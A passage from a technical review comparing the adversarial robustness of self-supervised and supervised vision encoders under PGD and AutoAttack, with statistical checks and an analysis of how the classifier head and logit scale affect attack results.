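These figures come from a short project summary in which Parmar doesn't give the number of PGD steps, the step size or the number of images, so the PGD scores can't be reproduced exactly. The comparison with AutoAttack still shows that PGD overstated robust accuracy, by at least 8.8 points for DINOv2-Giant and at least 2.1 for MoCo v3-Large, because both attacks give upper bounds. If DINOv2-Giant is the more robust of the two on these images, its lead can't exceed the 3.28% accuracy it keeps under AutoAttack.

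AutoAttack differs from plain PGD in several ways, and the overall score doesn't show which of them removed DINOv2's lead. Separate scores for AutoAttack's four parts would help identify the cause. If Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss is enough to remove the lead, the original PGD probably used too few steps or a poor step size. If only the targeted attacks remove it, the cross-entropy loss is the more likely problem.

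The base models that Çağatan and colleagues tested show a similar reversal at the same budget. DINOv2 scores slightly higher than MoCo v3 under FGSM (14.2% against 13.2%) and slightly lower under PGD-20 (0.75% against 1.14%). It also scores lower under the ℓ2 attack. This makes it more likely that MoCo v3 does overtake DINOv2 under a stronger attack, though the two studies used different models and attacks.

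### Could the second reversal be chance?

MoCo v3-Large's lead under AutoAttack is only 0.6 points. A different random selection of test images would have given slightly different scores, so a gap this small might disappear or change direction. If the two encoders' scores came from independent samples of n images each, the standard error of the gap would be

√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 0.0328 and 0.0388. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the encoders were equally accurate under the attack.

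| Number of images | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.7 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 11% |
| 50,000 | 0.12 | 5.1 | less than one in a million |

The conclusion about whether the order reverses depends on the number of images attacked, and evaluators often use only part of a test set because strong attacks are slow. For example, *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports attacks on 1,000 of 5,000 images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images.

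Parmar probably tested on 5,000 images. All seven accuracies under PGD or AutoAttack in the summary end in an even digit. That would always happen with 5,000 images, because each image is worth 0.02 percentage points, but with 50,000 it would have a probability of only 1 in 128. A sample of 1,000 is impossible, because 3.28% of it isn't a whole number of images. With 5,000 images, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold of 1.96.

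PGD's six-point gap in the other direction is almost 11 standard errors with 5,000 images. Chance can't explain DINOv2's lead under PGD, and it is very unlikely to explain the disappearance of that lead under AutoAttack. Only the final order is in doubt. (When Parmar removed a batch-normalisation layer from the heads, MoCo v3's lead under AutoAttack grew to 3.2 points, which is well beyond sampling error.)

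### What a paired test would add

The calculation above treats the two samples as independent, but both encoders almost certainly faced the same images. A paired test makes use of this. It ignores the images on which both encoders succeed or both fail, and counts only those that separate them. If b images fool only DINOv2 and c images fool only MoCo v3, the gap in standard errors is about

(b − c) / √(b + c)

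which is the basis of McNemar's test. With 5,000 images, MoCo v3 classifies 194 correctly under AutoAttack and DINOv2 classifies 164 correctly, so b − c is always 30. The sum b + c depends on how many images the two encoders have in common.

| Correct for both | Correct only for MoCo v3 | Correct only for DINOv2 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 188 | 158 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 144 | 114 | 1.9 |
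| 100 | 94 | 64 | 2.4 |
| 150 | 44 | 14 | 3.9 |

If the results for the two encoders were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about six images. The real overlap is probably larger, since some images are easy for any good encoder. With an overlap of 62 or more, the gap would pass the usual threshold. Parmar could work this out without new attacks, using only the list of images each encoder classified correctly.

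Even a paired test can mislead if the evaluator chooses the pair of encoders after seeing the results. Among many pairs with similar scores, a few will swap places by chance, so a reversal found by searching a large table needs stronger evidence than one the evaluator set out to test.

### DINOv3 and JEPA encoders

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of newer encoders, such as DINOv3 and the JEPA family, on image classification at several white-box PGD settings. JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) encoders learn by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image instead of its pixels.

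Part of the reason may be practical. According to *CanViT* (2026), DINOv3 came with an ImageNet linear head only for its largest model, which has seven billion parameters. Anyone attacking a smaller version has to train a head first.

Most robustness results for JEPA encoders come from tests other than PGD attacks. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four encoders for chest X-rays, but only with black-box attacks and ordinary image changes such as noise. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) evaluates V-JEPA, a family of video encoders, on corrupted images.

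*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports white-box attacks on LeWorldModel, a JEPA system for planning a robot's actions. LeWorldModel predicts how each action will change a scene and looks for actions that bring the predicted features close to those of a goal image. The attacker alters the goal image so that its features resemble those of a scene with an object in a different place. The attack succeeds if the planner pursues the wrong goal.

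In a simulated block-pushing task, planning succeeded in 87.0% of episodes without an attack. With an attack, it succeeded in 79.0% at a budget of 1/255, 62.0% at 2/255, 32.3% at 4/255 and 21.3% at 8/255. Random noise at 8/255 had no effect. When the planner received a real image of the false goal, it succeeded in 18.3% of episodes, so the floor in this task is about 18%.

Bhosikar and colleagues replayed the same 300 episodes with the same random seeds, which allowed a paired comparison. They estimated a fall of 54.7 points at 4/255, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7 to 60.7.

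At a budget of 4/255, the attack's success also rose with the number of steps. The attack takes PGD steps of a tenth of the budget, then steps of one whole grey level. With five steps of each kind, the encoder's features placed the block nearer to the false position than the true one in 57% of scenes. The share was 70% with 20 PGD steps and five grey-level steps, and 73% with 100 and 20. A ten-step evaluation would thus have understated the success of the 120-step attack by 16 points, but a 25-step evaluation would have understated it by only 3.

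These experiments involve only one kind of encoder, so they can't show a reversal. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, attacked LeWorldModel and DINO World Model, which plans using DINOv2 features. In the block-pushing task, they used a perturbation budget of 8/255 on both models to move the features towards those of a different scene. The attack covered 69% of the squared distance to the target on LeWorldModel and 68% on DINO World Model.

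The near-tie is weak evidence of which encoder is more robust, because each percentage is relative to distances in that encoder's own feature space. The choice of attack also changes the percentage by far more than the one point between the encoders. At the same budget and on the same task, Bhosikar and colleagues covered 97% of the squared distance on LeWorldModel, using a target scene in which only the block had moved.

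### When a reversal tells us about the encoders

Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget but not on the attack used to measure it. If two encoders change order when only the attack changes, at least one of the attacks missed more vulnerable images on one encoder than on the other. MAE's high score under FGSM shows that its loss is hard to search in one step, but an attacker can overcome this by taking more steps, so it doesn't make MAE robust.

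The order under the stronger attack is better supported, but it still rests on two upper bounds on robust accuracy. Under PGD-40 at 1/255, DINO keeps 8.36% accuracy and MAE 1.92%. For MAE to be the more robust network, PGD would have to have missed adversarial examples for more than 77% of the images that DINO still classified correctly. That share seems large, but AutoAttack lowered DINOv2-Giant's accuracy by nearly as much (73%) compared with Parmar's PGD.

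DINO's accuracy barely changed between 20 and 40 steps, but this is only mildly reassuring, because PGD can also level off when it is stuck in a loop. AutoAttack on both networks would be a much better test.

A reversal that appears when the budget changes can be evidence about the encoders. Under PGD-20, the base DINOv2 model scores higher than MAE at 0.25/255 (48.5% against 45.1%) but lower at 1/255 (0.75% against 2.73%). DINOv2 may resist very small perturbations better and slightly larger ones worse, but the evidence is weak because both scores at 1/255 are close to zero and MAE's was still falling when the number of steps doubled.

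The most convincing reversal is between architectures, and it appears under every attack. In tests by Çağatan and colleagues using PGD-20 at 0.25/255, MoCo v3 is well ahead of DINO with a ResNet-50, but DINO leads by 13 points with a base transformer and by 18 with a small one. FGSM, ℓ2 PGD and Square Attack produce the same order for each architecture. An unsuitable step size is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, and whether DINO or MoCo v3 is more robust seems to depend on the architecture.

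## Do published comparisons agree on which pretraining is more robust?

Published comparisons disagree on whether self-supervised encoders are more or less robust than supervised ones. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) found supervised pretraining less robust in every architecture it tested with both kinds. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) found contrastive encoders less robust than supervised ones. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference between DINO and supervised transformers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found MAE much less robust than other pretraining methods.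 Differences in attack settings can explain some of the disagreement, but the studies also used different heads and different supervised networks.

### Five comparisons and their settings

The table covers the ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. "Inferred" means that the paper doesn't clearly state which head was used, so the table lists the one that the clean accuracy suggests. BEiT and PeCo are masked-prediction methods, and CLIP trains an encoder on images paired with captions.

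| Study | Encoders | Architecture | Head | Budgets (/255) | PGD steps | Step size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and colleagues | DINO, supervised | ViT-S, ViT-B, ResNet-50 | Linear for DINO (inferred) | 0.26, 7.65, 25.5 | Not reported | Not reported | No significant difference |
| Gupta and colleagues | SimCLR, SwAV, BYOL, MoCo v3, DINO, supervised | ResNet-50, ViT-B | Linear (inferred) | 0.25, 1 | 40 | Not in main paper | Contrastive less robust than supervised |
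| Huang and colleagues | MAE, BEiT, PeCo, MoCo v3, supervised | ViT-B | Fine-tuned | 0.5, 1 | 20 | Not reported | MAE weakest, MoCo v3 slightly strongest |
| Goldblum and colleagues | DINO, MoCo v3, MAE, VICReg, CLIP, supervised | ResNet-50, ViT-S, ViT-B and others | Fine-tuned (inferred) | 1, 2 | 20 | ε/5 | Supervised always less robust |
| Çağatan and colleagues | Seven self-supervised, supervised | ResNet-50, some ViTs | Linear (MAE fine-tuned) | 0.25, 1 | 20 and 40 | Not reported | Self-supervised generally more robust |

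### DINO and supervised transformers

Rando and colleagues chose their budgets by looking at attacked images. On the 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.001 produced no visible artefacts, 0.03 produced small ones and 0.1 produced obvious ones. The table gives accuracy (%) for the two base-sized transformers.

| Encoder | FGSM, 0.001 | PGD, 0.001 | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 58.9 | 56.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
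| Supervised | 55.1 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 0.7 |

Under PGD at 0.03, a floor effect would hide any real difference. At 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, DINO leads by 9.1 points. The sample is 3,000 images according to the text and the whole validation set according to a table caption, but even with 3,000 this gap is about seven standard errors. The PGD results therefore favour DINO at the smaller budget but don't show which network is more robust at the larger one. A test using only FGSM at 0.03 would have favoured the supervised network by 15 points.

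Other measurements of DINO at almost the same budget are close to 56.8%. Gupta and colleagues measured 58.0%, and Çağatan and colleagues measured 57.9%. The supervised scores agree less well. Gupta and colleagues' supervised ViT-B scored 59.6% under attack, 12 points more than Rando and colleagues' network. Their clean accuracies also differ (81.1% and 80.2%), so these are probably two different networks.

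### Contrastive features on a sphere

Gupta and colleagues' claim covers contrastive learning, not self-supervision in general. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR scale all feature vectors to the same length, so they all lie on a sphere. Because these methods train without labels, their negatives include images of the same class, which Gupta and colleagues call false negatives. The features spread evenly over the sphere, so each class covers a wide region with little space between it and its neighbours, and a small perturbation is enough to move an image near the edge of its class into another. Supervised training can instead pull a class into a tight cluster.

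To test this, they trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs each, with nearly the same augmentations, and averaged five runs. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, accuracy was 13.7% with self-supervised contrastive training, 18.6% with ordinary supervised training, and 24.3% with a supervised contrastive method that uses labels to avoid false negatives. The self-supervised networks came last under every attack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The average distance between classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class for the supervised contrastive method and 1.19 times for the self-supervised one.

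They also tested the suspected cause, false negatives, by filtering out likely ones during pretraining. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, which closed about half of the gap to the supervised contrastive network. Because the training was matched and the attack was strong, this is better evidence about a pretraining objective than a comparison of downloaded encoders can provide.

The argument is weakest in going from features to pixels, because an encoder with narrow gaps between classes can still be robust if its features barely move when the pixels change. Gupta and colleagues call the connection between these gaps and robustness intuitive and rely on deep classifiers being fairly smooth. Çağatan and colleagues measured distances between and within classes for their own CIFAR-10 encoders and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in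 *Adversarial robustness of self supervised learning features*, reached the opposite conclusion about contrastive learning, finding its features more resistant to attack than supervised ones.

On ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues attacked published encoders. SimCLR, SwAV and MoCo v3 lost a larger share of their accuracy than the supervised networks, while BYOL, which uses no negatives, did slightly better than the supervised ResNet-50. (SwAV has no contrastive loss, but its clustering rule also spreads features evenly.)

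The studies by Gupta and colleagues and by Çağatan and colleagues agree on the encoders they both tested, although the second group says its findings contradict the first. Both studies put BYOL ahead of the supervised ResNet-50, with SimCLR and SwAV well behind, and both put DINO ahead of MoCo v3 among base transformers. The contradiction comes from two ResNet-50s that Gupta and colleagues didn't test. MoCo v3, which is contrastive, is among the most robust, and DINO, which uses no negatives, is among the least. These two cases are enough to reject a general rule that encoders trained without negatives are more robust, but they don't contradict the controlled CIFAR experiments.

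### Different PGD results on the same encoders

The two studies overlap enough to compare their attacks as well. Both ran FGSM at 0.25/255, and their scores for BYOL, SimCLR and the DINO and MoCo v3 transformers match to within 0.04 points, so they almost certainly attacked the same networks. However, their 40-step PGD scores at the same budget differ widely. The table gives accuracy (%) at 0.25/255.

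| Encoder | PGD-40, Çağatan and colleagues | PGD-40, Gupta and colleagues | AutoAttack, Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 39.82 | 32.61 | 17.34 |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | 35.39 | 28.22 | 16.16 |
| SwAV, ResNet-50 | 26.73 | 11.73 | 10.81 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 26.79 | 10.89 | 4.41 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 57.89 | 57.95 | 51.46 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 45.10 | 39.89 | 27.88 |

The network, budget and number of steps are the same, so PGD's step size is a plausible cause of the 16-point difference on SimCLR, though random starts or the choice of which image to keep could also contribute. At a budget of 1/255, Gupta and colleagues' attack is instead the weaker one for most of these encoders. It leaves DINO's transformer with 14.1% accuracy, compared with 8.4% under the other attack. A fixed step size that suits one budget better than the other would produce this reversal.

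The AutoAttack column shows that Çağatan and colleagues' PGD overstated the robust accuracy of BYOL and SimCLR by at least 22 points at this budget, but that of DINO's transformer by perhaps as little as 6. This justifies the doubts about those PGD scores, which had risen slightly between 20 and 40 steps. The encoders still rank in broadly the same order under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack reverses one close result between DINO and supervised training in Gupta and colleagues' data. At a budget of 0.25/255, their supervised ViT-B leads the DINO ViT-B by 1.6 points under PGD but trails it by 4.5 points under AutoAttack (47.0% against 51.5%). AutoAttack gives the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy for both networks.

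### An average over 34 attacks

Çağatan and colleagues base their conclusion on averages. They ran 18 attacks that tailor the change to each image and 16 universal attacks, which apply the same change to every image. The table gives the averages (%) for the ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Its third column leaves out three very weak attacks: one that alters a single pixel, SPSA (which estimates gradients from random changes) and TAP (which is meant to fool other networks).

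| Encoder | 18 tailored attacks | Without the three weak ones | 16 universal attacks | All 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 34.0 | 26.4 | 47.8 | 40.5 |
| BYOL | 32.9 | 25.0 | 45.8 | 38.9 |
| VICReg | 33.1 | 26.0 | 41.3 | 37.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 33.1 | 26.0 | 40.2 | 36.5 |
| Supervised | 31.4 | 23.6 | 38.0 | 34.5 |
| DINO | 27.3 | 18.4 | 41.9 | 34.2 |
| SwAV | 27.9 | 19.0 | 37.8 | 32.6 |
| SimCLR | 26.6 | 18.8 | 38.3 | 32.1 |

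The three weak attacks leave between 63% and 75% accuracy and account for more than a third of the supervised network's average over the tailored attacks. DINO's average is higher than SimCLR's with these attacks included and lower without them. The single-pixel attack lowers each encoder's accuracy by only two or three points, so including it favors DINO for its higher clean accuracy (75.3%, against 68.9% for SimCLR) rather than its robustness.

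At the other extreme, an attack called EADEN reduces every encoder's accuracy to 0%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack reduces it to at most 0.2%. Both search for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, so you can't tell from a score of zero how large the change was. EADEN's zeros lower every encoder's average but don't affect the ranking.

Robust accuracy is a worst case, so AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Adding attacks at the same budget can then lower the measured accuracy but can't raise it, and an attack that never fools the model leaves it unchanged. When accuracy is averaged over attacks, that same attack raises the score. The average also mixes several budgets and norms, so it doesn't estimate robust accuracy for any one of them.

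Çağatan and colleagues have good reason to want a variety of attacks, because many evaluations built around FGSM and PGD neglect universal perturbations. These are a realistic threat, since an attacker can prepare one perturbation and reuse it across images. But a universal perturbation can't do more damage than the best tailored ones with the same budget, because the attacker could always apply the universal one to every image. DINO is about ten points behind the supervised network under PGD-20 at 0.25/255 and four points ahead on the universal average, but the overall average combines the two kinds of attack and makes the networks look equal.

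The ranking also depends on the measure. Çağatan and colleagues mostly compare the share of clean accuracy that each encoder loses. Three encoders have lower averages than the supervised network, but only SwAV loses a larger share (57% compared with 55%). SimCLR loses 53%, because its clean accuracy is lower than the supervised network's.

Their verdict is also limited to classification. It holds for linear probes on other datasets, where the supervised network and SwAV lost the most. In segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, all the frozen encoders lost between 73% and 78% of their score. In person detection, the supervised encoder lost 79% and VICReg, one of the stronger encoders on ImageNet, lost 84%. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the parts added for these tasks matter more than the encoder.

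### MAE and its pretraining target

Huang and colleagues compared ViT-B encoders after 100 epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet. BEiT and PeCo, like MAE, learn by filling in hidden patches, but they predict a code for each patch instead of its pixels. A separate network supplies the codes, which are meant to capture content and leave out fine detail. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Encoder | Clean | PGD-20, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD-20, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
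|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

MAE is last at 0.5/255 under both PGD and AutoAttack, so its weakness doesn't depend on PGD. PeCo's strength does depend on PGD, since at the same budget it is five points ahead of the supervised network under PGD but two points behind it under AutoAttack. MoCo v3 leads at 0.5/255 under both attacks and loses first place to PeCo only under PGD at 1/255. Huang and colleagues attribute MoCo v3's slight advantage to stronger augmentation during pretraining.

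They trace MAE's weakness to its pretraining target. Predicting raw pixels rewards an encoder for keeping fine texture, which is where adversarial changes to natural images are mostly found. When they filtered fine detail out of clean images, MAE lost more accuracy than the other encoders. They also repeated MAE's pretraining with an extra loss that compares the reconstruction with the original in another network's features. Accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.3% under PGD at 1/255 and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack, both higher than any encoder in the table. This supports their explanation, although fine-tuning may also play a part, since they note that MAE is often fine-tuned with larger learning rates for the pretrained layers.

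Their ℓ2 results are harder to interpret. MAE and the supervised network have similar accuracy under PGD (58.4% and 58.7%), but only 5.9% and 13.7% under AutoAttack. If both budgets use the same pixel scale, AutoAttack had about half the budget of PGD (0.2 against 0.39). In that case, PGD missed perturbations that fool the supervised network on at least 45% of the images, so the similar PGD accuracies are not evidence that the two networks are equally robust.

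### Four studies at the same budget

Goldblum and colleagues conclude most clearly that self-supervised pretraining is more robust. With a ResNet-50 at a budget of 1/255, their supervised network kept 28.8% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for VICReg and 35.8% for DINO. The gap was larger for small transformers, where the supervised network kept 21.2%, DINO 47.9% and MoCo v3 48.6%. Four of the five studies attacked base transformers with PGD at a stated budget of 1/255, and the table compares the accuracy (%) they reported.

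| Encoder | Gupta and colleagues, linear | Çağatan and colleagues, linear except MAE | Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned | Goldblum and colleagues, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 27.5 | – | 8.8 | 27.1 |
| MoCo v3 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 11.9 | 55.4 |
| DINO | 14.1 | 8.6 | – | 53.6 |
| MAE | – | 2.7 | 1.9 | 50.9 |

Three of these groups ran 20-step attacks on a fine-tuned MAE with a clean accuracy of about 83.5%. Two found almost no accuracy left, and the third found 51%. Goldblum and colleagues' step size of ε/5 can't explain the difference, because 20 steps of that size add up to four times the perturbation budget.

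A normalisation mistake in Goldblum and colleagues' attack might explain the difference, though this is only a guess from the numbers. If the attack applied the budget to normalised pixel values, 1/255 would really have been about 0.23/255. At 0.25/255, Çağatan and colleagues measured 45% for MAE, close to Goldblum and colleagues' 51%. The results for VICReg's ResNet-50 roughly fit the same conversion. It kept 36.6% in Goldblum and colleagues' test, while Çağatan and colleagues measured 42.4% at 0.25/255 but only 1.5% at 1/255. Goldblum and colleagues released their code, so someone could check whether it contains this mistake.

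An error of this kind would change the perturbation budget to which their ranking applies, but it wouldn't explain why supervised encoders are more robust in some studies and self-supervised encoders in others. A likely cause is the choice between a linear probe and fine-tuning. The supervised transformer is 25 points ahead of MoCo v3 with linear probes, but MoCo v3 is ahead in both studies with fine-tuning, by 3 and 28 points.

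The three studies also used different supervised networks, as their clean accuracies of 81.1%, 81.8% and 79.2% show, and these may differ in training recipe or data. A self-supervised encoder can beat one supervised network and lose to another. For example, the DINO ResNet-50 is seven points ahead of the supervised network in Goldblum and colleagues' test but well behind in Çağatan and colleagues' under FGSM, PGD and the ℓ2 attack. Here too, both the head and the supervised network changed between the tests.

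Architecture can matter as much as pretraining. In Goldblum and colleagues' results, ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, kept 55.3% with supervised training on ImageNet, twice the supervised ViT-B's score and equal to the best self-supervised transformer's. The test included no self-supervised ConvNeXt, so their rule about supervised pretraining covers only ResNet-50 and the two sizes of ViT. They also concluded that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks. Gupta and colleagues found the reverse in their checkpoints but declined to attribute it to architecture.

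Pretraining data had a smaller effect than pretraining method. With supervised training on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, ViT-B's result was 23.0% instead of 27.1%. The difference was four points, compared with 28 points between supervised training and MoCo v3.

The hardest conflict to explain is over MAE. Huang and colleagues found it 7 points behind the supervised ViT-B at 1/255, and Goldblum and colleagues found it 24 points ahead. Both used fine-tuned encoders, ImageNet and 20 steps, so the remaining possible causes are the supervised network, the details of fine-tuning and the true size of the budget. Running one attack on both supervised networks and both versions of MAE would separate the effect of the attack from that of the networks.

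## How much of the measured robustness comes from the classifier on top?

Parmar removed one layer from the head on MoCo v3 and almost doubled the network's accuracy under PGD. The head determines which changes in the features cause an error, so a different head can make the whole network more or less robust. The attack's gradient also passes through the head, so a head can make PGD fail without making the network more robust. Attacks that don't use the head show that standard encoders are fragile on their own, but these attacks don't reliably rank encoders by robustness.

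### How the head steers the attack

A linear head has a weight vector wᵢ and a constant bᵢ for each class i. It turns the encoder's features f(x) into class scores, known as logits:

zᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

If an attack changes the features by Δf, class i overtakes the true class y when

(wᵢ − w_y) · Δf > z_y − zᵢ

The right-hand side is the margin on the clean image. The encoder determines which Δf an attacker can produce within the budget, while the head determines the size of the margin and which parts of Δf help overcome it. Two heads on the same frozen encoder can therefore give the same prediction for every clean image and still differ in robust accuracy.

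The head also sets the direction of the attack. If pᵢ is the probability of class i, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes

PGD thus pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, and the more probable ones get more weight.

### The same predictions on a different scale

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant doesn't change which one is largest, so predictions on clean and attacked images stay the same, as does robust accuracy. But it does change the probabilities, which can stop an attack that uses the cross-entropy loss.

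With two classes and a margin of m, the wrong class has a probability of 1/(1 + eᵐ). The table shows what happens to an image with a margin of 2 as the logits grow.

| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Wrong-class probability | True-class probability in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 60 | 120 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | 1 |

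PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one until it rounds to zero. 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so at a margin of 20 the true-class probability rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to 0. If the software computes the wrong-class probability as 1 minus the true-class probability, the whole gradient is zero and PGD fails, as it did on the ballot-mark networks. Software that computes the wrong-class probability directly keeps part of the gradient at larger margins, but beyond a margin of about 104 that probability also rounds to zero.

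Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a defended CIFAR-10 network, first with the original logits and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack much more effective without changing the network's predictions.

With three or more classes, the scale of the logits also affects the direction of the gradient. If the logits of two wrong classes are 2 and 3 below that of the true class, the closer class gets 2.7 times as much weight in the gradient. Multiplying the logits by ten raises this ratio to about 22,000, and dividing them by ten lowers it to 1.1. A larger scale therefore concentrates the attack on the closest wrong class, while a smaller one spreads it over all the wrong classes, including many that no change within the budget could reach.

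### A loss that ignores the scale

The difference of logits ratio (DLR), the second loss in AutoAttack, avoids this dependence on scale. Croce and Hein define it as

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Logits of 10, 6 and 2, with the true class first, give a DLR of −0.5, and so do logits of 1,000, 600 and 200. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change DLR either, because it cancels out in both differences. The value lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive once the prediction is wrong.

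The simpler margin loss, max zᵢ − z_y, also avoids probabilities, but its size still depends on the scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble. In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 defended networks, replacing cross-entropy in PGD with momentum lowered average accuracy by more than four points, to 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD's adaptive step size made much less difference. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than five points better. (DLR needs at least three classes, so a two-class head calls for the margin loss.)

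The usual training of a linear probe does not fix the scale of its logits. A higher learning rate, longer training or weaker regularisation can make them larger, so two research groups can attack the same encoder using probes whose logits differ greatly in scale.

### What one batch-normalisation layer changed

Some linear probes include a batch-normalisation layer between the encoder and the linear layer. After training, it applies a fixed formula to each feature fⱼ:

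γⱼ(fⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ + βⱼ

Here μⱼ and σⱼ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γⱼ and βⱼ are learned. Because all four numbers are fixed after training, the normalisation and the linear layer together are equivalent to a single linear layer. Removing the normalisation doesn't limit which classifiers the head can represent, but it can change which one training finds.

Parmar tested heads with and without this layer on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255. The table gives accuracy (%).

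| Encoder and head | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3-Large, with the layer | 5.98 | 3.88 |
| MoCo v3-Large, without it | 11.32 | 6.26 |
| DINOv2-Giant, with the layer | 12.12 | 3.28 |
| DINOv2-Giant, without it | Not reported | 3.08 |

Removing the layer from MoCo v3 lowered its clean accuracy by only 1.78 points. If DINOv2 keeps its layer, its lead over MoCo v3 under PGD falls from 6.1 points to 0.8. Under AutoAttack, MoCo v3 was ahead even before its layer was removed. Parmar concludes that much of the gap between the encoders comes from the classifier. Removing DINOv2's layer reduced its robustness, although the drop under AutoAttack was only 0.2 points, well within chance.

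The gain for MoCo v3 probably arose both because the network became more robust and because the attacks became less successful. If removing the layer had only rescaled the logits, attacks with the DLR loss would have worked exactly as before. But accuracy under AutoAttack, which relies heavily on DLR, rose by 2.4 points, which is more than five standard errors with the 5,000 test images that Parmar probably used. The new head's class boundaries are therefore most likely harder to cross. One possible reason is that batch normalisation divides each feature by its spread. This gives more influence to features that hardly vary between clean images, and small pixel changes may shift some of these a long way relative to their spread.

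Removing the layer raised accuracy under PGD by 5.3 points, more than twice the gain under AutoAttack, so at least part of PGD's gain seems to come from a weaker attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 35% lower than under PGD with the layer and 45% lower without it, so PGD missed a larger share of the vulnerable images once the layer was removed. The logit scale may be responsible. Parmar reports that the effect followed the layer's average scale, which was above 1 for MoCo v3 and below 1 for DINOv2. Removing a scale above 1 tends to shrink the logits and spread the cross-entropy gradient over more of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes.

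Even the gain under AutoAttack doesn't prove greater robustness, because both scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy. A further test that takes little compute would be to classify the adversarial images that fooled the old head with the new one. If any of them also fool the new head where the direct attack had failed, its measured accuracy would drop.

### Do the logits change more than the features?

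Çağatan and colleagues tried to work out whether the encoder or the head is responsible for the damage. They attacked their eight ResNet-50 encoders with FGSM and compared the clean features f and logits z with the attacked ones, f′ and z′. They used two ratios:

D = mean(1 − cos(z, z′)) / mean(1 − cos(f, f′))

M = mean ‖z − z′‖₂ / mean ‖f − f′‖₂

The direction ratio D is above 1 when the attack turns the logits further than the features, as measured by cosine similarity. The magnitude ratio M is the distance the logits move per unit of distance the features move. The table shows both ratios on CIFAR-10, along with the share of clean accuracy each network lost.

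| Encoder | Linear probe: accuracy lost | D | M | Fine-tuned: accuracy lost | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 79% | 3.1 | 3.0 | 17% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| DINO | 71% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 20% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| BYOL | 67% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 31% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 65% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 64% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 31% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| VICReg | 64% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 29% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| SimCLR | 58% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 31% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
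| Supervised | 53% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 35% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

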